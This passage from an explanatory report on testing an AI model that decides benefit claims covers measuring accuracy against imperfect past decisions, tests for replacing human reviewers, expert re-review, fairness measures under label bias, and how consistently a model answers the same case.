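Suppose the reviewers are right on 85% of claims and a model is right on 95%. Both will be right on 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75% of claims and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%, so the model's decisions will match the reviewers' on 81.5% of claims.

| Compared with the recorded decision | How often right | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect model** | 100% | 85% |
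| **Very accurate model** | 95% | 81.5% |
| **Fairly accurate model** | 90% | 78% |
| **Another reviewer** | 85% | 74.5% |

The model gets one claim in twenty wrong, but a score of 81.5% makes it look as if it gets nearly one in five wrong. The office should therefore publish how often two reviewers agree with each other next to how often the model agrees with them.

The last row also works backwards. If two reviewers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the office can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree:

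r = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

The 2014 NeurIPS committees agreed on 74.1% of papers, which gives r = (1 + √0.482) ÷ 2 = 84.7%. This assumes that every paper has a right decision, which is doubtful for borderline papers.

The estimate will usually be too high because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of the claims are easy and every reviewer gets them right, while each reviewer is right on 70% of the hard half. Each reviewer is then right on 85% of claims overall. Two reviewers agree on all the easy claims and on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the hard ones, or 79% in total, but the formula gives an accuracy of 88% for that rate of agreement. If reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes, the estimate rises further.

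Errors that reviewers share matter even more when the model makes them too. Suppose the reviewers decided 850 of 1,000 claims correctly and 150 wrongly. One model decides every claim correctly. Another has learned the reviewers' habits, so it repeats 100 of their 150 errors and makes 20 of its own on the other 850 claims.

| | Agrees where reviewers were right | Agrees where reviewers were wrong | Agreement | Accuracy |
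|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect model** | 850 of 850 | 0 of 150 | 85% | 100% |
| **Model that copies errors** | 830 of 850 | 100 of 150 | 93% | 88% |

A score above r is therefore a warning sign. In the first example of 200 benefit claims, the model matched 87% of the reference answers. If those answers were recorded decisions and the reviewers were right 85% of the time, the formula would put the model's accuracy at an impossible 103%. With only 200 claims, chance could explain the two-point gap between 87% and 85%. If it doesn't, either the reviewers were more accurate than the office thought or the model shares some of their errors.

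Models are sometimes much more accurate than the people whose answers would serve as the standard. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and had people and language models predict it from the rest of the text. The signed contracts supplied the right answers. Experienced lawyers recovered 59% of the missing terms and the models recovered 88%. If the lawyers' and models' errors were independent, both would be right on only 52% of the terms. A tester who used the lawyers' answers as the reference would then score the models at no more than 57%, even if the two gave the same answer whenever both were wrong. The models' advantage came largely from knowing what is usual. They were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms and right about 60% of the time on unusual ones, where they still did better than every human group.

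### Two tests for replacing a reviewer

If no reviewer is perfect, it may be fairer to judge the model by whether it does as well as a typical reviewer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a procedure for testing this that gives a yes-or-no result. An annotator is anyone who labels cases, such as a benefit reviewer.

1. At least three reviewers and the model decide the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen cases.
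2. The tester sets one reviewer aside, say Anna. For each case, the tester counts how many of the other reviewers agree with Anna and how many agree with the model.
3. The tester works out how often the model matches the others at least as well as Anna does, and how often Anna matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
4. The model beats Anna if its share is reliably higher than hers minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. The suggested allowance is 20 points if the reviewers are experts, 15 if they are trained workers and 10 if they are untrained online workers.
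5. The tester repeats this for every reviewer, using a stricter standard of proof because several comparisons give luck several chances. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 claims, Anna matches her colleagues better than the model does on 15, the model matches them better on 7, and the other 78 are ties. Anna does at least as well as the model on 93% of claims, and the model does at least as well as Anna on 85%, which is 8 points lower. With an allowance of 20 points, the model still counts as beating her, because 100 claims are enough to show that the true gap is below 20. It doesn't with an allowance of 10 points, because the true gap could easily be larger.

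The allowance can therefore decide the result. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every model passed with an allowance above 30 points and almost none passed with one below 5. The allowance is largest when the model is compared with experts, because they are the most expensive to hire. That makes sense for a researcher labelling restaurant reviews, but in a benefit office the extra mistakes harm claimants. The office should base the allowance on how many extra errors it can justify, and may want the model to beat more than half of the reviewers; the procedure permits both changes.

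The test also has a weakness when most cases have the same answer. In one set of ratings, the reviewers' majority vote was the top mark for 89% of the items. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always gave the top mark would pass, because it would tie with the reviewer on nearly every item. Likewise, if only 5% of applicants receive a grant, a model that refused every application could pass. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to cases with the rarer answer.

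In a variant of the test for an office that trusts only one expert, the expert decides a sample of claims, and the tester checks whether the model or an ordinary reviewer matches the expert more often. In another variant, the tester knows the right answers and sets the allowance to zero. This variant can show when an average is misleading. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats their average of 60 but beats only one of them.

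In the standard version, each reviewer has to decide at least 30 of the test cases, and preferably more. Many offices can't arrange this, because no two reviewers share enough cases. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes the requirement. The AltRA-Test needs at least three human decisions on every case, but the reviewers can differ from case to case. An office whose archive has one decision per claim still needs new reviews, but it can divide them among whoever is free.

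The AltRA-Test runs several hundred rounds. In each round, it draws a random sample of cases, allowing repeats, and picks three of the human decisions on each case. It measures agreement among the three with a statistic related to Cohen's kappa that works for more than two people. Then it replaces one of the three decisions with the model's and measures agreement again. By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so agreement with the model included has to stay above 0.56. The model passes if it stays within the allowance in at least 95% of rounds.

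About 100 cases are often enough for the AltRA-Test, but yes-or-no decisions need more. In simulations with 200 cases, a model that was truly better than the reviewers passed at least 98% of the time when there were four or more possible answers, and 82% of the time when there were two. The test also requires some agreement among reviewers. When human agreement was below 0.05, a model that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

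They applied it to 18 models and 20 collections of human judgments, such as ratings of summaries and of abusive language. Models passed in 35% of the combinations of model and collection with one standard prompt, and in 47% with each model's best prompt. The team could check the test itself on one collection, of labelled photographs, because the right answers were known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of these passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works for tasks in which people are usually right, as they were here in 94% of cases, but weaker evidence that it would work in an office where many of the recorded decisions are wrong.

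Neither test shows that the model decides correctly. In the Alternative Annotator Test, a model that always gave the majority answer would get a perfect score, even on claims where the majority was wrong. Three reviewers who all consider "short periods" too vague to count as evidence will refuse the warehouse worker's claim, and a model that approves it will score lower. Omar and colleagues simulated reviewers who tended to make the same mistake. A more accurate model that avoided the mistake passed 91% of the time, compared with 100% for one that shared it.

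Weak reviewers can also make a model look good, so Calderon and colleagues say testers should always report how well the reviewers agreed with one another. A model can pass overall but fail for one group of reviewers. Omar and colleagues tested models against human ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe, and four models passed when compared with all the raters together. When the team repeated the test separately for 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race, three of the four failed in the Latinx group. These results show how well models match raters' opinions, not how they treat claimants, so an office needs a separate test of fairness to claimants.

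Passing the AltRA-Test also does not justify full automation. The test replaces only one decision in three, so it does not show that three copies of the model could replace a whole appeal panel. Even where one person decides each claim, a model that misreads a rule may affect every claim, whereas one of ten reviewers making the same mistake would affect only about a tenth of them.

### How to run a re-review

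To find out whether the model or the reviewer was right, the office needs experts to review the claims again. The experts should not see the recorded decision, the model's answer, any appeal result or one another's answers. The office should also mix claims on which the model and the reviewer agreed with claims on which they didn't. Otherwise the experts will know that every claim is in dispute and may look for problems they would normally pass over.

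*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a re-review of this type. It covered 400 pairs drawn at random from 6,913, each made up of a case and a version of it with one piece of evidence changed. Three people judged each pair independently, without seeing the expected decision for the changed version, the models' judgments or one another's answers. They then discussed their disagreements, settled them by going back to the text and the instructions, and recorded their reasons. The expected decision was right for 385 of the 400 changed versions, or 96.25%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But the reviewers saw the decision on each original case and were told to assume it was correct, so the re-review could not detect errors in those decisions. A benefit office would have the same problem if it showed its experts the old refusal letters.

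Several experts are better than one if their errors are independent. If each is right 85% of the time, the majority of three is right 93.9% of the time (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15). Hansen cautions that averaging cancels out people's errors only if there are many people and their errors are evenly balanced around the truth. Experts should also be able to answer "either decision was reasonable", so that the office doesn't count a difference of judgment as a mistake.

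The office should forbid the experts from using a language model for the re-review. Hansen cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of online crowd workers use one for their tasks. Professional adjudicators may do so less often, but if any of them do, the office is partly comparing the model with itself.

Re-reviewing only the disagreements takes less work, but it misses the claims that the model and the reviewers both got wrong. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 claims, and the experts side with the model on 120 of these and with the reviewers on 80. If the office assumes that all 800 agreements are correct, the model is right on 920 claims and the reviewers on 880. If the experts also check a random sample of the agreements and find that 6% are wrong, then about 48 of the 800 are wrong and 752 are correct. The model is then right on about 872 claims and the reviewers on about 832.

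| | Only disagreements reviewed | Agreements sampled too |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreements that were correct** | 800 (assumed) | 752 |
| **Model right** | 800 + 120 = 920 (92%) | 752 + 120 = 872 (87.2%) |
| **Reviewers right** | 800 + 80 = 880 (88%) | 752 + 80 = 832 (83.2%) |
| **Difference** | 4 points | 4 points |

The difference stays at 4 points because an error that both made lowers both scores equally. The margin of error on that difference is about 2.8 points, so the model is probably better. Reviewing the disagreements is enough if the office only wants to know which is more accurate. But if it wants to tell the public how often the model is right, it also has to check the agreements, because they contain the copied errors.

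The check on agreements needs a reasonably large sample. If the 6% comes from 6 errors in 100 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%, which puts the model's accuracy between about 82% and 90%.

The same figures suggest that the errors were not independent. Of the 1,000 claims, the reviewers were wrong on 168 and the model on 128. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 22 claims (0.168 × 0.128 × 1,000), but both were wrong on about 48. Some of those 48 claims may just have been hard. The experts' written reasons can help the office separate these from claims on which the model repeated a bad habit of the reviewers.

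### Using a small expert sample to correct estimates for the whole archive

An office with 10,000 old claims can't have experts decide them all again, but it can estimate what they would have found. Suppose the model disagrees with the record on 2,000 of the claims. The experts review 200 of these disagreements and 200 of the 8,000 agreements, all chosen at random. As before, the model is right on 60% of the disagreements and 94% of the agreements, so it is right on 120 + 188 = 308 of the 400 reviewed claims, or 77%.

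That figure is too low because disagreements make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the archive. To correct it, the office counts each reviewed disagreement as 10 claims (2,000 ÷ 200) and each reviewed agreement as 40 (8,000 ÷ 200). The model is then right on an estimated 120 × 10 + 188 × 40 = 8,720 of the 10,000 claims, or 87.2%. This works only if every claim had a known chance of selection above zero. If a manager picks interesting files by hand, nobody can work out the right weights.

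The office can also use the model's answers to estimate quantities such as the share of past claimants who deserved the benefit. This method, called prediction-powered inference, takes the model's answers on every claim and uses a sample reviewed by experts to correct their bias. Suppose the model approves 31% of the 10,000 claims. On a random sample of 400, the experts approve 34% and the model approves 30%. The model is therefore about 4 points too strict, and the corrected estimate is 31 + 4 = 35%.

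Adding the model's answers can reduce the margin of error. The expert sample alone would give an estimate of 34% with a margin of 4.6 points. If the experts and the model disagree on 48 of the 400 claims, the corrected estimate has a margin of 3.4 points, which would take about 760 expert reviews without the model. The model doesn't have to be unbiased, because the sample measures its bias. But if it disagreed with the experts much more often, the correction would be so uncertain that the expert sample alone would give a better estimate.

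Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, go further and choose claims for expert review as the work proceeds. Their method sends experts more of the claims whose human answer is hard to predict, and weights each one by its chance of selection. It also lets the office check the result after every review and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Ordinary margins of error aren't reliable when used this way, because someone who keeps checking may stop when the estimate is precise but wrong.

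In a test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human judgments to narrow the estimate to a range 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. By the usual formula, an ordinary random sample of about 385 gives a range of that width if the office fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result only once. An office that can plan its re-review should use a fixed sample, and keep the more flexible method for work that arrives continuously.

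## When the past decisions are biased

Averaging several reviewers' opinions reduces random error, because one reviewer's harshness offsets another's leniency. But it doesn't reduce label bias that the reviewers share, because those errors all go in the same direction. Guerdan and colleagues describe a similar distinction between reliability (repeated measurements agree) and validity (they measure the right thing).

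Suppose reviewers score claims out of 100 and approve those that reach 60. A claim from someone in group A and a claim from someone in group B both deserve 62. Each reviewer's score varies at random around the deserved score, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Every reviewer also unknowingly takes 5 points off group B claims, perhaps because they distrust letters from clinics in one district.

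| Chance of a wrong refusal | One reviewer | Average of 25 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A claimant** | 42% | 16% |
| **Group B claimant** | 62% | 93% |

Adding reviewers makes the group B claimant more likely to be refused, because the average settles at 57. It would settle above 60 only if fewer than two in five reviewers shared the bias.

### How a correct model can look unfair

Suppose an office has decided claims from two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in each group are eligible. Past reviewers approved all 500 eligible people in group A but only 400 of those in group B, and they refused everyone who was ineligible. The office now tests a model that decides every claim correctly and another that copies the reviewers exactly.

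| | Correct model: A | Correct model: B | Copying model: A | Copying model: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the record** | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| **False refusals, as a share of recorded approvals** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **False approvals, as a share of recorded refusals** | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| **Approval rate** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| **Eligible people refused (unknown to the office)** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

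The correct model approves the 100 eligible people in group B whom reviewers refused. The record contains 600 refusals for that group, so the model's false approval rate appears to be 100 ÷ 600 = 16.7%. It therefore fails an equal-error test, which requires both kinds of error to be equally common in both groups. The copying model passes, although it refuses one in five eligible people in group B. *False Confidence* (2026), a study of software that outlines structures in medical scans, warns that a biased reference can make a fairness audit show a false gap between groups, as it does here for the correct model, or hide a real one, as it does for the copying model.

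A model can copy the reviewers this closely only if something in the files, such as the clinic's address, identifies the 100 people they wrongly refused. Suppose instead that the reviewers refused 100 of the 500 eligible people in group B at random, and that a biased model independently refuses 100 of the 500 at random. The model then refuses about 80 of the 400 people the reviewers approved, or 20%, compared with none in group A. Testing against the record now reveals the bias and correctly measures its size, because the model also refuses 20% of all eligible people in group B.

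Blum and Stangl (2019) analyse this random case mathematically in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They show that, when measured on the biased record, the best possible model has equal false-refusal rates for the two groups but unequal false-approval rates. They assume that both groups have the same share of eligible people and that the wrong refusals fall at random among the eligible members of group B. An office can't take the second assumption for granted, because prejudiced refusals often depend on details in the file.

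### What the common fairness measures can still show

The approval-rate ratio divides one group's approval rate by the other's. It uses only the model's answers, so errors in the recorded decisions can't distort it. The correct model's ratio is 50 ÷ 50 = 1, and the copying model's is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. This is the only measure in the example that exposes the copying model, but it doesn't show why the rates differ. If only 400 people in group B were eligible, a correct model would also have a ratio of 0.8. The measure also leaves out people who never applied. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) give the example of a firm that could look fair judged only on its applicants, because women know not to apply.

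Comparing false-refusal rates depends on reviewers' past decisions, because the office counts false refusals among the people reviewers approved. The comparison still works if reviewers wrongly refused members of one group at random, but it fails if they were too generous to the other group. Suppose they had approved 100 ineligible people in group A, bringing its approvals to 600. A correct model would refuse those 100, so its false-refusal rate for group A would appear to be 16.7%, as if it were biased against the group that reviewers had favoured.

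Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, tested these patterns by adding errors to three datasets on credit and income. They trained models to meet a fairness measure on the altered records, then checked whether the models also met it on the originals. When the errors were wrong refusals in the disadvantaged group, equal approval rates and equal false-refusal rates carried over, but equal false-approval rates did not. When the errors were wrong approvals in the advantaged group, equal approval rates and equal false-approval rates carried over, but equal false-refusal rates generally didn't. An office therefore needs some idea of who gained or lost from the old errors before it can choose a measure.

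Calibration by group means that a predicted probability corresponds to the same approval rate in each group. If the office calculates those rates from the record, a model scores better by predicting that the old bias will continue. In the example, reviewers approved 80% of the eligible people in group B. A model that can't predict which 80% were approved will be well calibrated if it gives all 500 an 80% chance and gives eligible people in group A 100%. With a cut-off of 90%, the office would refuse everyone in group B. A model that gave eligible people in both groups 100% would be right, but would look overconfident about group B. Calibration against a biased record can show how well a model forecasts the reviewers' decisions in each group, but not whether it treats the groups fairly.

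These measures can also conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial score used in US criminal courts, wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than White defendants. Critics replied that the score was calibrated. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) recounts the debate and the mathematical result that followed. If the recorded outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect tool can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups.

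Fawkes and colleagues compared how much different measures depend on data quality. They found at least one of three serious measurement problems in each of 14 datasets that researchers commonly use for fairness studies. Equal approval rates were the most robust measure, and predictive parity was the most fragile. Predictive parity compares the share of a model's approvals that match the reference answer between groups. In the two-group example, the correct model's shares would be 100% for group A and 80% for group B.

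### Testing whether past reviewers discriminated

An office can also look for bias in the old decisions. A lower approval rate for one group is weak evidence of bias, because reviewers may have had good reasons that the data don't record. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at what happened after approval, a method now called the outcome test. If a lender approves only exceptionally strong applicants from group B, borrowers from group B should repay more often than those from group A.

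The main objection is that discrimination concerns borderline cases, while the test compares averages. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches of cars. Suppose each White driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police who search everyone with at least a 10% chance apply the same standard to both groups, but they find contraband in 75% of searches of White drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that they searched Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

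Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, reduce this problem by requiring both that a group is approved less often and that its approved members do better. In one of their examples, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Approved borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time, compared with 64% in the other. That gap alone would suggest discrimination against the first group, but the first group also gets loans more often, so the combined test shows no evidence of discrimination.

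They prove that the combined test is right if the share of applicants who belong to one group steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the chance of repayment increases. This condition is more likely to hold when staff find both groups equally easy to assess. It held approximately in the data they checked on lending, law-school admissions, bail and police stops. When it doesn't hold, the combined test can also be wrong. In another of their examples, a lender applies the same 50% standard but can distinguish good from bad risks more easily in one group. That group gets fewer loans (38% against 50%) and repays more often (67% against 62%), so the test wrongly finds discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues construct a case in which both signs point to the wrong group as the victim.

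*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) applied the combined test to 10,416 borderline submissions to the ICLR conference. When reviewer scores were equal, area chairs were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept papers without an author from a top-25 institution. Nearly all of the gap came from papers already posted online under their authors' names, even though the conference is supposed to hide authors' identities from reviewers. The gap was 3.4 points for those papers and 0.2 points for the others.

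The team then compared how the papers fared afterwards. Unlike a refused loan applicant, a rejected paper can still be judged by its later record, such as publication at another conference and citations. If chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' accepted papers should have done better than other accepted papers, and their rejected papers better than other rejected papers. The team found no reliable evidence of this in any of 27 comparisons.

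This result does not show that the chairs decided fairly. They may have treated a famous institution as a sign of quality. If they were right on average, borderline papers from both groups would do equally well afterwards and the outcome test would show no bias, even though the chairs had used information that the rules forbid. Prestige can also attract citations, which could hide that the chairs held everyone else to a higher standard, although the team adjusted for authors' earlier citations.

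The same difficulty affects loans. Fawkes and colleagues note that a bank also sets the interest rate, and a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay. If the bank charges group B more, the extra defaults could hide that it also demanded stronger applications from them. A benefit office usually has no later outcome to use. It could compare how often each group wins on appeal, but the kinds of people who appeal may differ between groups.

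### How a model takes in old bias

Training a model on an office's own past decisions can make their bias worse. Suppose 100 applicants from group B have similar files, and 60 of them are eligible. Reviewers refuse the 40 ineligible applicants and wrongly refuse 15 of the eligible ones, leaving 45 approvals and 55 refusals on record. If the model can't tell these files apart, it matches the record best by refusing all 100. Blum and Stangl prove that training for accuracy alone can produce this result. Liao and Naghizadeh found the same effect in an experiment with US credit scores. When they lowered Black applicants' recorded chances of repayment, even by a fairly small amount, the rule that looked most profitable excluded all of those applicants.

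General-purpose language models learn from a much wider range of text, and developers then tune them with selected examples of good answers. These models don't necessarily copy human bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 models profiles of job candidates in 177 occupations. They compared the results with earlier experiments in which researchers sent applications to employers.

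| Positive responses, compared with similar candidates | Human employers | Tuned language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Black candidates, compared with White** | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| **Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled** | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |
| **Women, compared with men** | 4% more | 13% more |

The comparison is rough because the models and the employers assessed different applications. The effect of tuning is clearer because the team compared ten models before and after it. Tuning made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. But it also greatly increased the models' response to qualifications, which had hardly affected their decisions before. Part of the growth in the demographic effects may therefore come from tuned models responding more strongly to everything in the profile.

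These results complicate a test against past decisions. If past reviewers penalised Black applicants and the model slightly favours them, the model will correct the old bias in some of the cases where it disagrees with the reviewers and make new errors in others. The agreement rate doesn't separate the two. A paired test can show whether race changes the model's answer.

An office can also pass old bias on to a model by showing it past decisions as examples, and this influence can be strong. Yao and colleagues tested it by showing seven models nearly identical past cases alongside 65 close-call requests for refunds, repairs and similar help. In one request, a guest wanted money back because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused all six times when the three past cases were marked as denied. When the researchers changed those denials to approvals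 and kept the facts the same, it approved all six times.

Across all the requests, changing the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also shifted towards the recorded decisions, by 11 to 36 points depending on the model and the set of past cases. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable shift in that direction. With one set of past cases, Sol shifted 8 points in the opposite direction.

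In a separate run, warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria are decisive reduced the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8. Telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1.

Errors in a case archive had a similar effect. When the researchers reversed every decision in the archive and a search program chose the past cases, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the reversed decisions. It still moved 15.6 points when the archive contained no near-copies of the request.

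Even correct past decisions can make a model worse. On the requests that human annotators had also judged, showing retrieved cases with correct decisions lowered agreement with the annotators by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol, compared with showing no cases. Most of these requests had no clear answer under the policy, so the annotators' judgment is an imperfect standard. The researchers chose requests on which DeepSeek's decisions were inconsistent, so the effects would probably be smaller on routine claims. They did not test bias against a group, but a search for similar cases could easily carry such bias into the model's decisions. For example, it might match a group B claimant with others from the same clinic, whose claims reviewers had unfairly refused.

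The mix of examples can matter too. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, judge whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They showed it four worked examples and varied how many had the verdict "yes".

| Verdicts in the four examples | Model accepted | Humans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **1 yes, 3 no** | 58.0% | 56.5% |
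| **2 yes, 2 no (two sets)** | 55.0% and 55.5% | 56.5% |
| **3 yes, 1 no** | 86.0% | 56.5% |

With mostly "yes" examples, the model wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Mostly "no" examples caused no matching drop, and a second collection of videos gave the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues think that the model already tended to accept answers and that the "yes" examples strengthened this tendency. The evidence is limited to one small model and one set of examples for each skew, and the mostly "yes" set also contained a different mix of questions. They recommend balancing the examples and averaging the results over several sets, which is easy to apply. An office should also check the balance within each group, since a set could be half approvals overall even if every group B example is a refusal.

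### Remedies and their limits

**Re-review by group** gives the most direct evidence. In the two-group example, the office could have experts re-decide 150 randomly chosen refusals from each group. They would overturn about 25 in group B (16.7%, plus or minus 6 points) and none in group A, so the true rate in group A is probably below 2%. The office should also check approvals, in case reviewers were too generous to one group.

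Software that searches for suspicious decisions can't fully replace the experts. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested one such method on images by deliberately damaging one group's labels. The method's estimate of that group's error rate rose from 3.1% to 15.0% at the highest level of damage, while its estimate for the other group stayed at about 3%. But the method is reliable only when the bias is moderate. If reviewers treat a whole group wrongly, the software has few correct decisions to compare with the wrong ones. A small set of trustworthy labels confirms the bias directly.

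Experts may share the reviewers' bias, so the office should hide names, addresses and other signs of group membership where the claim doesn't depend on them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing groups' rates before trusting experts who agree with one another, but they caution that this check isn't conclusive. Re-review can't repair a file that was biased from the start. If interviewers wrote down less of what group B claimants told them, the experts will read the same incomplete notes. Liao and Naghizadeh found that errors in the evidence, rather than in the decisions, can disrupt all the fairness measures they studied, including equal approval rates.

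**Excluding biased periods** works if the office knows when the bias occurred. Suppose a court struck down the office's guidance on clinic letters in June 2024. The office can leave all decisions made under that guidance out of the test and any examples it shows the model. But reviewers may have kept following the old guidance out of habit, and people who expected a refusal may still not have applied. The office shouldn't remove only the suspect refusals, because that would leave group B with too few refusals to measure false approvals properly. Exclusion also doesn't remove the bias from a model that has already learned from those decisions.

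**Sensitivity analysis** shows how much label bias it would take to change a conclusion. Suppose a model approves 30 of the 500 claims that reviewers refused in group A (6%) and 100 of the 600 they refused in group B (16.7%). If the only wrong refusals were 68 of those 100 in group B, the model's actual false approval rate for group B is 32 ÷ 532 = 6%, and the gap disappears. Experts can re-review the 100 claims to see whether 68 is realistic.

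The results also depend on which of the reviewers' refusals were wrong. If the model also refused the 68 eligible people, the false-approval rate for group B would be 100 ÷ 532 = 18.8%. The gap would be wider than it first appeared, and the model would have 68 false refusals that don't appear in the record. The office therefore also has to re-review some of the cases that both the reviewers and the model refused.

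Fogliato and colleagues applied this reasoning to COMPAS. Its data record whether defendants were arrested again, and arrests may miss more of the offences committed by White defendants than by Black defendants. They examined what would happen if 12% of White defendants had reoffended without being arrested, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Under most assumptions about which White defendants these were, the gaps between the groups in COMPAS's errors became larger. Some people had attributed those gaps to different reoffending rates, so they might have expected equal rates to remove them.

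The analysis can also be inconclusive. Fawkes and colleagues found that for some measures, realistic amounts of bias allowed such a wide range of results that the fairness test gave no useful information. To narrow that range, the office would have to learn more about the faults in the old files, usually by paying for new expert decisions, because adding more files with the same faults would not help.

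## Testing whether the same case gets the same answer

An office can find some of a model's faults without a reference answer by comparing the model's answers with one another. If a model approves the warehouse worker's claim on Monday and refuses the same file on Tuesday, it can't be right both times. This test doesn't use past decisions, so bias in those records doesn't distort it.

The tester reruns each case, either unchanged or with a change that should not affect the decision. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes. The tests start with unchanged cases and end with the change that matters most for fairness.

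| Test | Change to the warehouse worker's case |
|---|---|
| **Identical repeats** | None |
| **Reordered options** | The prompt asks for "refuse or approve" instead of "approve or refuse" |
| **Reworded facts** | "Her standing time is about fifteen minutes" becomes "She can stand for about fifteen minutes" |
| **Irrelevant details** | The file mentions that her sister drove her to the interview |
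| **Group membership** | Her name or neighbourhood suggests a different ethnic group |

### Identical repeats

Suppose the office has finished its final test and sends the same 140 claims to the model four more times. Each claim now has five answers, which make ten pairs. The model gives the same answer all five times on 120 claims, splits four to one on 12 and splits three to two on 8. A four-to-one split contains 4 pairs that disagree and a three-to-two split contains 6, so 12 × 4 + 8 × 6 = 96 of the 1,400 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 6.9%. But 20 of the 140 claims, or 14%, received both answers, and that share can rise but not fall with more runs. Published studies use both figures, so readers need to check which one a study reports.

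In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked language models 500 questions, 20 times each, drawn from US appeal decisions in which one judge had dissented. Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis; the models had weighed the arguments differently. The questions were hard and the models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current model would handle routine claims.

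In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each, with six yes-or-no decisions per case, and compared pairs of answers to the same decision. For their main model, which the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of pairs disagreed. The rate ranged from 2.2% for whether to send a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and both extremes came from very small models of nearly the same size. An office therefore can't infer a model's disagreement rate from its size or maker.

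Most of the variation came from a few close decisions. The main model gave the same answer all ten times on 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev marked one set of answers five times, and every verdict that changed had an average probability within 10 points of 50%. If a model approves a claim with probability p on each run, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 90% and 50% when p is 50%.

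An unclear question can also cause variation. The prompt in the medical test gave no criteria for caution about controlled drugs, so the model may have interpreted the question differently each time. If the answers of a model reviewing benefit claims vary mostly on whether a condition will "probably" last a year, a clearer instruction may help more than a different model.

Another remedy is to run each case several times and take the majority answer. With five runs, this removed 39% of the main model's disagreement, though the estimate is rough (18% to 64%). Voting makes a mistake more common if the model already makes it on most runs, as happens with reviewers who share a bias. If the model is right about a claim on only 40% of runs, a five-run vote will be right 32% of the time.

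### Setting the randomness to zero

Many models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each next piece of text. At zero, a model always picks the most probable piece, so in theory the same input always produces the same answer.

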